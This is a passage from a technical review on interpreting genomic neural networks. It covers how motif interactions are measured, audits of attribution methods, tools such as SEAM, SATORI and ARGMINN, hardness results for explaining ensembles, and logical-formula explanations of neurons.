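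The starting point of a decomposition is also a choice. *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD* starts from the function's mean instead of the output with nothing present, then adds a contribution from each input, a term for each pair and so on. Suppose A and B are each present in half of the inputs, independently. Let *a*′ be ½ when A is present and −½ when it is absent, and define *b*′ the same way for B. Then AND is ¼ + ½*a*′ + ½*b*′ + *a*′*b*′, and OR is ¾ + ½*a*′ + ½*b*′ − *a*′*b*′. The single-motif contributions are again identical, and apart from the mean, the two functions differ only in the sign of the pair term.

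### Interactions that are not in the data

A nonzero interaction in a trained network does not prove that the motifs interact biologically, partly because the interaction depends on the scale of measurement. If a sequence yields 10 counts of protein binding with neither motif, 20 with either one alone and 40 with both, the second difference is +10. On a logarithmic scale it is 0, because each motif doubles the count.

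In *Look at the Loss*, Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) measured how often networks produce false interactions. They generated 100,000 DNA sequences of 100 letters each. A quarter contained only a GATA1 motif, a quarter only a TAL1 motif, a quarter both and a quarter neither. In one version of the data, the two motifs' contributions to the binding counts added up. In another, the expected count grew faster than the sum. They trained 45 networks on each version and calculated the second difference by replacing motifs with random letters.

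On the additive data, the correct interaction was zero, but all 45 networks showed interactions far larger than those at the same positions in shuffled sequences. The false interactions were largest where the motifs' separate effects were large. Subtracting them from the predictions often improved accuracy on new sequences, so they were errors by the networks. One likely cause is that the networks learned to predict square-root-transformed counts, while Finkelstein and colleagues computed interactions after converting the predictions back. An error in fitting the transformed values could then appear as an interaction. Researchers in the field routinely apply similar transformations to counts.

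Their remedy is to subtract the interaction and check the network's predictions on held-out sequences. If the predictions get significantly worse, the interaction is more likely to be real. One statistical test classified every network correctly. Another, which compared the errors sequence by sequence, recognised all 45 networks trained on real interactions but also found a false interaction in 1 of 45 additive networks. That rose to 19 of 45 when the networks handled the ends of sequences differently.

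### How many combinations there are, and how rare each is

If the interacting motifs aren't known in advance, a researcher has to search for them. A hundred motifs form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Even if there were no interactions, testing every pair and triple at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 250 false positives among the pairs and about 8,000 among the triples.

Data for each combination also run out quickly. Suppose each motif occurs in 1% of sequences, independently of the others. A pair then occurs in 1 sequence of 10,000 and a triple in 1 of a million. In a million sequences, one particular pair is distributed as follows:

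| The sequence contains | Expected number |
|---|---|
| A and B | 100 |
| only A | 9,900 |
| only B | 9,900 |
| neither | 980,100 |

A particular triple occurs about once in the same million sequences, which is too few to learn anything about it.

Lemanczyk, Kock and colleagues (2026) faced the search problem with real motifs in *BaGGLS*. They started with 755 human motifs from JASPAR, which form 284,635 pairs, and each of their evaluation sets had 2,000 sequences. To keep the analysis manageable, they dropped combinations that rarely occurred, which left 745 pairs, about 0.26% of the total. Such a filter is hard to avoid, but it removes rare interactions before the analysis starts, however strong they are.

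Real motifs are not independent. If A and B usually occur together, the data contain many sequences with both but few with only one. This limits how much the co-occurrence helps, because calculating the second difference requires sequences with both motifs, only A, only B, and neither.

Much of the difficulty with combinations comes from waiting for them to turn up in existing sequences, and it is reduced when researchers can run a trained network on sequences they design. For one background sequence, testing 100 motifs takes 1 run with no motifs, 100 with one and 4,950 with two, or 5,051 in total. Adding every triple brings this to 166,751, still an ordinary amount of computation for a small network. Motif syntax adds many more runs. With 100 possible distances and both orders, the pairs alone have 990,000 arrangements, before counting orientation, so tools that estimate interactions in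 genomic models have to narrow the search.

### Why top examples need contrast cases

The same scarcity affects example lists, which are also ambiguous. Suppose the 20 sequences that most strongly activate a feature all contain A and B. A reader would naturally describe the feature as "A and B", but at least two other features would produce the same list.

A feature may respond only to motif A, in data where motif B usually appears with A. If B is present in 95% of the sequences that contain A, there is a 36% chance that all of the top 20 examples also contain B.

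The other is a feature that adds up its inputs, like the AND neuron without its −1. It outputs 1 for either motif alone and 2 for both. In a set of 10,000 sequences with the frequencies above, only about one contains both motifs, so most of the top 20 would contain a single motif, and a reader would see that either is enough. In a million sequences, about 100 contain both, so they fill the top 20 and the feature looks like a conjunction. More data makes the list more misleading here because the list shows only the sequences with the highest outputs.

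Sequences that contain only A or only B would show whether the feature requires both motifs, but they can never appear in the list for a real conjunction, because the feature's response to them is zero. Paulo and colleagues found that sampling examples from the whole range of activations can make descriptions less narrow, but this does not supply the missing sequences either. Adding random inactive sequences rarely helps. With the frequencies above, ten of them include at least one A-only sequence about 9% of the time, and both an A-only and a B-only sequence less than 1% of the time. Someone has to choose the A-only and B-only sequences deliberately, which requires already suspecting which motifs are involved.

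Training data need contrast cases for the same reason. In *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, every positive sequence contained motifs for both of the transcription factors ELF1 and SIX5, while each negative sequence contained a motif for only one of them. Each motif present appeared once or twice, so counting motifs would not separate the classes. The network reached 100% accuracy on held-out sequences, which it could not have done without combining the two motifs. If the negatives had contained neither motif, a network could have reached the same accuracy by detecting ELF1 alone. An explanation that named only ELF1 would then have been correct, because the network would have contained no interaction to find.

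To test whether a network has learned spacing, the positive and negative sequences need to differ in the distance between motifs. *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* placed the motifs of interacting pairs 8 to 15 letters apart in the positive sequences. The negative sequences used motifs from the same pool but kept them at least 40 letters apart, so a network couldn't succeed just by recognising the motifs. This doesn't entirely isolate spacing, because the positives contained three pairs and the negatives only one to three motifs, so a network could also use the number of motifs to tell them apart.

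### Finding the motifs without finding the rule

Attribution may miss some of the motifs in a conjunction that a network has learned. Lemanczyk, at the Hasso Plattner Institute, compared networks trained on two kinds of artificial sequences with JASPAR motifs. In the additive kind, each motif contributed a fixed amount. In the multiplicative kind, motifs also made a shared contribution that depended on the others being present. Lemanczyk used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well attribution scores picked out the letters that belonged to motifs. In preliminary results, the networks predicted about equally well, but attribution located fewer of the motifs in the multiplicative data.

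We would expect this from the AND neuron. On a sequence that contains A without B, *a* + *b* − 1 is zero, and removing A changes nothing. A therefore gets a score only on sequences that also contain B. If B occurs in 1% of sequences, a method that pools scores over many sequences has a hundredth as many useful sites for A as it would if the feature needed only A, and it could easily discard them as noise. Because the results are preliminary and have no published figures, we can't tell from them how much of the difference this explains.

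An importance map can mark every motif and still fail to reflect the rule that connects them. *Beyond Motif Localization* tested five attribution methods on artificial DNA with known rules. It measured whether the motifs received high importance and whether the signs of the importance scores satisfied the logic of the rule. The methods located motifs well but did poorly on the logic of conjunctions and of rules that depend on context. The maps also kept their structure as the researchers progressively randomised the network's weights, which suggests that part of what the maps highlight does not come from what the network learned.

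The networks may still learn the combinations. *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?* simulated more than 1,000 sets of rules based on motifs and found that most types of network can model both motifs and their interactions. Extracting motifs from the first layer and from gradients gave different but overlapping sets, so one method can find some motifs that the other misses.

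### Single motifs are often missed too

A recent audit shows that explanation methods often don't work well on single motifs either. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, trained three genomic models to predict the binding of five transcription factors and explained the predictions with five methods: integrated gradients, *in silico* mutagenesis, DeepLIFT, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. DeepLIFT compares activations with those on a reference input. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. The categorical Jacobian measures how changing one letter affects the model's predictions at every other position.

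The methods ranked the letters of the same sequences very differently. The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for *in silico* mutagenesis and LIME, and the correlation between integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian was slightly below zero. Agreement on the 20 most important letters was better than these correlations suggest. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients overlapped most, sharing 49.4% of all the letters that either method selected. Zhou and colleagues read this as agreement on fewer than half of the positions, but two lists of 20 with that overlap have about 13 letters in common.

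They then checked the explanations against known binding sites. For each sequence, they took the motif-length stretch with the highest total score and measured how much of it fell on the annotated site. The table gives the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3, one of the models.

| Transcription factor | Why Zhou and colleagues chose it | Median overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | long motif with a strong signal | above 0.5 for every method |
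| MAX | strong signal | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | short, variable motif of about 6 letters | 0.2 to 0.4, near zero for the categorical Jacobian |
| SP1 | binds in regions rich in G and C | near zero |
| TBP | binds in regions rich in A and T | near zero |

MAX was chosen as an easy case, so its low score is particularly discouraging. The near-zero scores for SP1 and TBP are harder to interpret. A model can predict binding in a GC-rich region from the region's overall composition, without using the motif, and in that case a map that doesn't highlight the motif may be accurate. Masking the letters that the methods ranked highest hardly lowered the predictions for these two proteins. This could be because the model relies on letters spread over the whole sequence, or because the methods rank the wrong letters.

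When a method misses single motifs, its scores for combinations also fall. If it finds each motif in 60% of sequences and its errors are independent, it will find both motifs of a pair in 36% and all three of a triple in 22%. This decline occurs even if the motifs don't interact and the logic combining them is not confusing. To show that a conjunction is harder to explain than its parts, researchers have to find a larger drop than this.

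The audit did not measure how well methods recover pairs. The categorical Jacobian scores every pair of positions, but Zhou and colleagues averaged these scores into one per position to compare it with the other methods, which discarded the information about pairs. Published research also provides little evidence of typical performance. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 genomics papers and found that 86% used a single interpretation method, and that most reported only one to three examples in which the explanation agreed with known biology.

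### What worst-case proofs say

Computer scientists have also studied how much computation it can take to explain a fully known model. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) study this for ensembles, which are groups of models that vote on the answer. They call a model interpretable if an algorithm can produce the explanation efficiently, whether or not a person would find it easy to read.

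One of their explanations is a sufficient set, meaning inputs that guarantee the prediction when held fixed, whatever values the other inputs take. In the example with both motifs, the smallest sufficient set is A and B under AND, and either motif alone under OR. Another explanation is the smallest set of inputs whose change could alter the prediction, which is one motif under AND and both under OR. In the table, "fast" means that some algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, and "hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP, which most experts doubt.

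| Task | One decision tree | One linear model | Ensemble of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | fast | fast | hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | hard | fast | hard |
| Find the smallest change | fast | fast | hard |
| Calculate exact Shapley values | fast | hard | hard |

Bassan and colleagues prove that an ensemble of just two linear models is already hard to explain. The reason is easiest to see when checking whether a set of inputs is sufficient for a prediction. A single linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. To check the set, one gives every input outside it its least favourable value and sees whether the prediction stays the same. With two models, a value that is unfavourable for one may be favourable for the other.

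Suppose the free inputs have weights 14, 23, 37 and 52 in both models, and each input is 0 or 1. One model outputs 0 when the weighted total is at most 75, and the other outputs 0 when it is at least 75. If the ensemble outputs 0 only when both models do, it outputs 0 only when the total is exactly 75. Checking whether the prediction is always 1 therefore requires knowing whether any of the weights add up to 75. Here 23 and 52 do, so the prediction is not always 1. Four inputs give only 16 subsets to try, but 100 inputs would give about 10³⁰, and no known method is fast for every choice of weights.

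By contrast, several kinds of explanation are still practical to compute for a few decision trees. Each tree's prediction comes from one of its leaves, so three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations of leaves, and an algorithm can check them all. The difficulty of computing an explanation can therefore depend more on the type of model than on the number of models.

The "two" in this result refers to models, not motifs. Working out how a feature depends on two known motifs takes only four runs of the network. The difficulty comes from the number of inputs that are free to vary. The proofs also concern the worst possible ensemble, and trained models may be much easier to explain. In the example, if the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can keep a table of all possible totals and answer quickly even with 100 inputs. Researchers can also accept approximate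 answers, for instance by estimating Shapley values from a sample of orders.

The theorem closest to the problem of motif combinations is by Bassan and colleagues, who prove that ensembles of many small models stay hard to explain even when every member has a fixed, small size. Their argument starts from formulas that are ORs of ANDs. A network that responds to any of hundreds of motif pairs computes a formula of this kind. Each pair is easy to describe, but no fast algorithm can find the smallest sufficient set for every such formula unless P equals NP.

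## Reading motif combinations out of genomic networks

Researchers who study genomic networks have advantages that the worst-case proofs leave out. They know how the layers connect, they have catalogues of likely motifs, and they can run the network on any sequence they choose. They can also design the network so that its weights are easier to read.

### Decoding one deep neuron

A neuron in a deep layer can respond to a whole arrangement of motifs, but pooling hides the exact letters that activate it. Suppose a neuron detects CACGTG through a pooling window of two letters, so it responds equally whether the motif starts at the first letter or the second. Averaging the sequences that activate it blurs the motif. The second and third positions are each half A and half C, and no position in the middle has a clear letter, although every sequence contains a perfect CACGTG.

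*NeuronMotif* (Wei, Hua and colleagues, 2021) separates the shifted copies before averaging. For a given neuron in a trained network, it collects sequences that activate the neuron using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters sequences and keeps the most successful ones. It then works backward through the layers. Sequences with shifted motifs produce nearly the same activations above a pooling step but different activations below it, so a clustering algorithm can use the lower activations to sort them into groups. Undoing one pooling step of size 2 requires two groups, and undoing two such steps requires four. Within each group, the motifs line up. The method then averages the group's sequences, giving more weight to those that activate the neuron more strongly, to produce a weight matrix as wide as the stretch of DNA that can affect the neuron.

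A neuron may also respond to different motifs in the same place, such as a motif and its reverse complement (the same site read from the other strand). A single matrix would misrepresent these alternatives. The consensus sequence, which has the most common letter at each position, can reveal such a mixture. If a group of sequences contains one pattern, its consensus activates the neuron about as strongly as the best sequences do, but if it contains two, the consensus may match neither, and the activation can fall below zero. Separating the mixture gives each alternative in an OR its own matrix and keeps the parts of an AND together in one.

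Wei and colleagues applied the method to Basset, a network with three convolutional layers that predicts which DNA is accessible to proteins. One third-layer neuron takes input from 132 letters of DNA. Its sequences fell into 12 groups, whose patterns were shifted by one letter from group to group and matched the motifs CTCF and DDIT3::CEBPA. In a ten-layer network, another neuron responded to the same two motifs at a fixed distance (hard syntax) and to two copies of that arrangement at a variable distance (soft syntax). A list of this neuron's motifs would have left out both kinds of syntax.

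Wei and colleagues checked the patterns against JASPAR and against footprints in five cell types. A footprint is a stretch of DNA that an enzyme cuts less often because a bound protein shields it. These checks are better evidence for the motifs than for the combination, because CTCF can leave a footprint with or without a partner. The method also shows only what activates a neuron, not how much the network's prediction depends on that neuron. If a network spreads a conjunction over several neurons, as in feature channel coding, decoding each neuron separately would give a mixture of pairs.

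### Changing the sequence

Deep feature interaction maps (DFIM), the method used in the experiment with ELF1 and SIX5, look for motif combinations in the network's response to mutations. DFIM computes attribution scores for a sequence, mutates one motif, B, and computes the scores again. If the score of another motif, A, changes, then A's contribution depends on B.

With deletion scores, this change would be exactly the second difference. DFIM instead uses DeepLIFT, which scores every letter in one pass, so one pass per mutation is enough to measure its effect on all the other motifs' scores. For ten candidate motifs, DFIM needs 11 passes, while deleting the motifs singly and in pairs takes 56 runs. However, errors in the attribution scores carry over into the estimated interactions.

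SQUID, an earlier method from the laboratory that later developed SEAM, approximates the network near one sequence with a simpler model. It generates many mutated copies of the sequence, records the network's predictions and fits a model with a weight for each letter and, optionally, each pair of letters. A fitted curve then converts the sum of the weights to the scale of the network's output. This curve can account for some interactions without pair weights. In the earlier example with binding counts of 10, 20, 20 and 40, an exponential curve fits all four numbers using only the weights for single letters. Pair weights are difficult to use because there are so many of them. A 200-letter sequence has 19,900 pairs of positions and, with three possible substitutions at each position, about 179,000 pair weights. Even with all of these, the model can represent an interaction between three letters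 only through the curve.

Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAM, a method that works with whole attribution maps, in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*. SEAM usually makes 100,000 copies of one genomic sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%. It then computes an attribution map for every copy, clusters the maps, and looks for the mutations that distinguish each cluster. The network relies on similar parts of the sequence for copies in the same cluster.

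Random mutation produces the contrast cases that natural sequences lack. If each letter has a 10% chance of mutating, a six-letter site stays intact in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the copies. For a sequence with two such sites, about 28,000 of 100,000 copies keep both, 25,000 keep only the first, 25,000 keep only the second and 22,000 keep neither. Real sites tolerate some mutations, so more copies would have working sites than these numbers suggest. Seitz and colleagues can measure interactions between motifs by comparing the predicted activity of clusters with different combinations of intact sites.

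They summarise each cluster by how varied its letters are at each position, measured as entropy in bits. With a 10% mutation rate, a position that makes no difference has an entropy of about 0.63 bits. A position at 0 bits has the same letter throughout the cluster, so this pattern of attribution depends on that letter. In clusters that have lost a site, entropy is higher than 0.63 bits at the site's positions. If any mutation breaks a six-letter site, each of its positions is mutated in about 21% of the copies with a broken site, giving about 1.1 bits.

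Seitz and colleagues applied SEAM to DeepSTARR, a network that predicts how strongly a stretch of fruit fly DNA boosts gene activity. Their sequence contained a site for AP-1, which raises activity. In one cluster, every copy of the sequence had the same single-letter mutation, which would appear in only about 3% of copies by chance. The cluster's average attribution map showed that the mutation had turned the AP-1 site into a site for TTK, a repressor, and predicted activity was far lower. An ordinary importance score from *in silico* mutagenesis would also have recorded the drop, but a reader would probably have attributed it to the loss of AP-1 alone. In another cluster, two mutations together moved the AP-1 site three letters to the right and left the activity about the same.

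Two specific substitutions occur together in about 110 of 100,000 copies, but three occur together in only about four, so a library of this size will miss most new arrangements that need three exact changes. SEAM also analyses one location in the genome at a time. Seitz and colleagues found similar results with different networks, attribution methods, mutation rates and numbers of clusters. This agreement rules out some artefacts of the procedure, but not errors that networks share, such as the false interactions in all 45 networks that Finkelstein and colleagues trained on additive data.

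The clusters also revealed a part of the attribution maps that hardly changed when the sequence was mutated. At the promoter of the human gene *PPIF*, this part followed the sequence's GC content, and subtracting it made the motifs clearer. This supports the idea that networks sometimes use a sequence's overall composition, which a map of individual binding sites can't show.

### Attention as a map of motif pairs

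Self-attention layers compare every position in a sequence with every other, so they seem to offer a ready-made map of motif pairs. The layer computes two vectors for each position, a query and a key, and compares them:

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The rows of *Q* and *K* are the queries and keys, and *d* is their length. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the resulting matrix is the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*.

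A method called SATORI turns these weights into a list of motif pairs. It trains a network with one convolutional layer followed by attention, and keeps the above-average attention weights. For each pair of convolutional filters, it tests whether the weights between their positions are higher in positive sequences than in a background set. Finally, it matches the filters to known motifs.

*A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions* tested SATORI on planted motif pairs. The three data sets each had 60,000 sequences of 300 letters and contained 40, 60 or 80 interacting pairs drawn from 20, 25 or 30 motifs. On the 60-pair data, the basic network had an AU-ROC of 0.88, but the pairs read from its attention had an F1 of only 0.33. Adding a recurrent layer, which processes the sequence in order, raised the AU-ROC to 0.96 and the F1 to 0.36.

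An F1 of 0.33 is low even for a search among so many pairs. Twenty-five motifs form 300 pairs, so someone who knew the motifs and named every pair would have a precision of 60/300, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.33. SATORI's task was harder because it also included identifying the motifs.

Part of the problem seems to lie in that first step. SATORI uses pooling windows of four letters or fewer to preserve the positions of motifs, and Koo and Eddy found that small windows can leave first-layer filters with only partial motifs. When the filters were set to known motifs instead of being trained, the recovered pairs were more accurate, although the network classified sequences less well. The combinations were just as complex as before, so the improvement in the pairs came from identifying the individual motifs correctly.

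The attention weights are also less specific to pairs than they look. In an example map from the evaluation, the planted motifs appear as vertical lines, which means positions throughout the sequence give them weight. A high weight between A and B may therefore show only that B is a motif.

Penalizing the entropy of the attention weights made the maps sparser and reduced false positives. With the penalty, SATORI recovered motif pairs more accurately than DFIM, and on the deeper network it ran more than 100 times faster. Deeper networks classified sequences better, but the pairs read from them were slightly less accurate, so the network that predicts best may not give the best explanation.

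There is no list of true motif pairs to score against for real DNA. For human promoters, the entropy penalty lowered the basic network's AU-ROC from 0.82 to 0.79 and increased the number of reported interactions, but the additional interactions could be discoveries or mistakes. A database of physical contacts between proteins offers a partial check, because some proteins cooperate on DNA without touching, and contact between two proteins doesn't mean they cooperate at a given site.

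### Networks built to be readable

Researchers can restrict what each layer of a network is able to learn instead of decoding an ordinary network. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* introduces ARGMINN, which has one layer for motifs and a few attention layers for their syntax. Training penalizes other active filters for having weights on the same letters as the filter that responds most strongly at a position, which pushes each filter towards a different motif. Every attention layer reads directly from the filters' responses, so a high attention score points to a position, and the filter active there identifies the motif. With *k* attention layers, the network can represent interactions of order *k*.

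On six simulated data sets, ARGMINN found each relevant motif exactly once and no spurious ones. TF-MoDISco found the same motifs 2 to 22 times each, along with 2 to 13 spurious patterns per data set. ARGMINN also recovered the syntax of the protein REST from real binding data. Its motif has two halves, which are either next to each other or about 9 to 14 letters apart.

The table compares its accuracy with that of a standard convolutional network and of ExplaiNN, which adds up the outputs of separate single-filter units.

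| Data | ARGMINN | Standard network | ExplaiNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated REST halves | 0.883 | 0.771 | 0.856 |
| CTCF binding | 0.769 | 0.775 | 0.782 |
| FOXA binding | 0.728 | 0.734 | 0.730 |
| Accessible DNA, HepG2 cells | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.741 |
| Accessible DNA, HL-60 cells | 0.753 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| Accessible DNA, K562 cells | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.774 |

ARGMINN trails the standard network by less than one percentage point on the real data. ExplaiNN beats the standard network on four of the five real data sets, despite its limited ability to combine motifs. It can handle a single AND by requiring a high total, but not a rule such as "A and B, or C and D". For that rule, the contributions of A and B must reach the threshold, and so must those of C and D, so all four must total at least twice the threshold. But A with C must stay below the threshold, and so must B with D, so the same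 four must also total less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. On a stricter REST test, where many negatives had both halves in the wrong order or orientation, ExplaiNN reached 73.4% accuracy and ARGMINN 90.9%. ExplaiNN's success on the real data suggests that rules of this kind add little to these particular yes-or-no predictions.

ARGMINN's explanations are also much harder to confirm outside simulations. On simulated data, 91% to 100% of the motif sites it reported were correct. On four real data sets, only 19% to 33% overlapped a known footprint. Footprint data are incomplete, so some of the other sites may be real. But scanning the DNA for ARGMINN's own motifs gave higher precision on all four data sets, so the attention scores did not improve precision there.

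To test whether the patterns ARGMINN recovered were enough to produce a prediction, researchers inserted its motifs into shuffled DNA at the spacings it had learned. Borzoi, an independently trained network, predicted accessibility similar to that of natural sequences. The designed sequences were compared only with natural and shuffled ones, so this result supports the motifs more than the spacing. Inserting the same motifs at other distances would test the spacing directly.

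#### Sparse motif layers for splicing

A similar design works for RNA splicing, in which a cell cuts segments called introns out of an RNA copy of a gene and joins the remaining exons. Proteins that bind the RNA help determine where the cell cuts. *Improved modeling of RNA-binding protein motifs in an interpretable neural model* (Gupta, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with a layer that marks the binding sites of 79 such proteins. Later layers combine these marks with a separate model of the splice sites to predict the cuts.

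The motif layer can mark at most 0.18% of positions for each protein. Without this limit, the marks could carry enough information for the later layers to reconstruct the RNA and learn splicing from the raw letters. To check this, Gupta and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct the sequence from the marks, and it got only 59% of the letters right.

With motifs fixed from laboratory measurements, the network identified 65.3% of splice sites in a quick training run. Letting training adjust the motifs raised this to 78.6%. Each adjusted motif could only mark sites that the original already scored highly, so it still corresponded to the same protein. Gupta and colleagues then connected the adjusted motifs to later layers that had been trained only with the fixed ones. Accuracy still rose, from about 68% to 71%, which suggests that the adjusted layer was marking better binding sites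 rather than passing hidden signals to the later layers.

The network is less accurate than SpliceAI, a standard network for the task. It also leaves the combinations largely unexplained, because Gupta and colleagues deliberately treated the later layers mostly as a black box. They probed those layers by deleting motifs. In one exon of the gene *DNAH14*, for example, motifs for the proteins RBM41 and TRA2A are the main reason the network recognises both splice sites. Deleting motifs one at a time can't show whether either motif would be enough on its own, for the same reason that deletion scores can't describe an OR.

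Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2023), in *SPARLING*, prove that training on the final output can be enough to recover the motifs if they are sparse, local and well separated, if their positions contain all the information needed for the output, and if changing a motif sometimes changes the output. Under these conditions, a network with the right sparsity and a small enough prediction error must have nearly the right motifs. In synthetic tasks, such as reading digits arranged in a circle, the method located the motifs with more than 90% accuracy. Binding sites on RNA can overlap, so the theorem does not cover splicing. It also does not limit how complicated the function that combines the motifs can be.

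#### Ten features instead of a network

*SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) fits models that people can read directly, such as decision trees and weighted sums, to labelled sequences instead of using a deep network. The features can be letters at fixed positions, counts of short patterns, or small programs that a language model writes, for example to measure the distance between two motifs. The system reduces each model to ten features. It then checks whether each feature is selected again on other samples of the data, whether it predicts the label on unseen sequences, and whether the model gets worse without it.

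The table compares the ten-feature models with a convolutional network by AU-ROC. The last column shows models built from up to ten motifs that TF-MoDISco extracted from that network.

| Task | SeqMaestro | Convolutional network | The network's motifs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Polycomb proteins start to act | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.837 |
| Where RNA polymerase pauses | 0.960 | 0.984 | 0.801 |
| Translation, from the region before the gene's coding part | 0.615 | 0.622 | none found |
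| Translation, from the coding part | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.813 |
| Translation, from the region after it | 0.729 | 0.759 | 0.698 |
| Whether PTBP1 silences an exon | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.722 |

The readable models are clearly less accurate than the network on pausing and on the region after the coding sequence, but about as accurate on the other tasks.

The PTBP1 task shows that an explanation can include the right motif and still fail. PTBP1 binds stretches rich in C and U. Binding before an exon generally makes the cell skip it, while binding after the exon often makes the cell include it. TF-MoDISco found three CU-rich motifs in the network, but the model built from them counted matches on both sides together, so opposite effects could cancel. One of SeqMaestro's decision trees splits exons by whether CU occurs at least five more times before the exon than after it. When it does, the share of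 silenced exons rises from 48% to 79%. The motif model scored poorly because its features left out position, not because the rule is hard to state.

SeqMaestro can also express motif syntax. In a model that distinguishes DNA accessible in the embryonic brain from DNA accessible in the limbs, one of the ten features counts pairs of TAAT-like sites 10 to 30 letters apart. However, the language model has to propose such a feature before the system can test it. If two motifs matter only through an XOR, neither predicts the label alone, and the system would find the rule only if a program or tree combined them. A good SeqMaestro model explains the data, but a neural network with the same accuracy may use different features.

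### Sparse autoencoders on genomic models

Sparse autoencoders don't require a special network or a list of candidate pairs. In 2025, researchers used them to recover motifs from the early layers of Borzoi. Work in 2026 reported gains on 42 of 55 concept evaluations in Evo 2, a language model trained on genomes, and other work that year tested binding features causally. Researchers found little regulatory logic when they applied sparse autoencoders to Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells.

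These results provide much more evidence about single motifs and known concepts than about rules such as "A and B within ten letters". The networks may not contain such rules, the autoencoders may miss them, or the studies may not have been designed to find them.

The choice of model and layer explains some of the gap. Early layers process short stretches of DNA, so motifs are easier to find there than arrangements of distant motifs. Geneformer and scGPT take gene activity as input rather than DNA sequence, so no autoencoder could find motif syntax in them. Any regulatory logic they contain would concern which genes influence which others. Evaluations based on known concepts can also miss combinations, because they count a latent for a pair of motifs only if that pair is on the list of concepts.

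The method may also be at fault, because the partial and merged latents that Nagai and colleagues found in genomic models would make a combination hard to recognise. Simulations show that the networks can learn interactions between motifs, but ExplaiNN's accuracy suggests that doing so improves predictions little on some real tasks.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by running the network on designed sequences that contain both motifs A and B, only A, only B, or neither. They would then calculate the second difference for the prediction and for each latent.

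| Prediction | Latents | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | no interaction between these motifs in the tested arrangement |
| nonzero | nonzero in at least one | a latent may represent the combination |
| nonzero | zero in all | the autoencoder missed it, or the network computes it in a later layer |

Researchers need the sequences with a single motif even when they can intervene on a latent, because switching off a latent for A, for B or for the pair could lower the prediction on a sequence that contains both motifs. Only the latent for the pair should be inactive both when A appears alone and when B appears alone.

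## Describing a feature with a logical formula or pattern language

A list of motifs doesn't show whether a feature needs all of them or any one of them. A logical formula does, by joining them with AND or OR. Several research groups have therefore restricted explanations to a small formal language and used a computer to search it for the formula that best matches a feature. Most of this work is on image and language models, where people have already labelled large numbers of objects and words. Researchers had not planted a known rule in any of the features below, so they could measure how well a formula matched a feature's responses but not whether it was the right formula.

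### Searching for a formula

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) introduced this approach by extending an earlier method called Network Dissection. Both methods need images in which people have marked what each pixel shows. Each label, such as "water" or "blue", has a concept mask, a grid with a 1 at each pixel where the label applies. The neuron also has a mask, with a 1 wherever its activation is in its top 0.5%. A label's score is the overlap between the two masks, calculated as the number of pixels marked 1 in both divided by the number marked 1 in either.

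Network Dissection explains a neuron with the single label that scores highest. Mu and Andreas also combine labels with AND, OR and NOT, which they apply to the labels' masks pixel by pixel.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method uses beam search. It keeps the ten best labels, extends each with every other label in turn, scores the results and again keeps the ten best. This repeats until the formulas reach a chosen number of labels.

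Suppose an image has 25 pixels and a neuron responds to white water. The neuron is active at four pixels, two in a waterfall and two in rapids. "Water" covers 12 pixels, including those four. "White" also covers 12 pixels, those four plus eight that show clouds. "Waterfall" covers only the two waterfall pixels.

| Formula | Pixels covered | Active pixels covered | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterfall | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
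| water | 12 | 4 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| white | 12 | 4 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| waterfall OR water | 12 | 4 | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| waterfall AND white | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| water AND white | 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 |

A search that keeps only one formula per step starts from "waterfall" and never improves on it. A search that keeps two also extends "water" or "white" and finds the correct formula. Beam search can easily miss a conjunction this way because each part on its own covers many pixels where the neuron is inactive, and so scores poorly.

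The pixel-by-pixel AND also cannot combine concepts that never occupy the same pixel. "Water AND white" works because one pixel can be both, but "boat AND bridge" is always empty. The running example has the same problem if the masks mark individual letters, because motif A and motif B occupy different letters. Mu and Andreas left spatial relations such as "above" and "below" to later work.

A second experiment avoided the problem by using a network that judges whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Its labels apply to the whole pair of sentences, so AND can join words that are far apart. A few labels describe a relation, such as the two sentences sharing more than 75% of their words. A label for "A and B within ten letters" would similarly describe a relation in DNA, but someone would have to think of adding it.

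### What a longer formula adds

Mu and Andreas used 1,105 labels to explain the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. Allowing up to ten labels per neuron instead of one raised the mean overlap by 68%, from 0.059 to 0.099, and further labels added little. In the sentence network, overlap was still rising with more than 30 labels.

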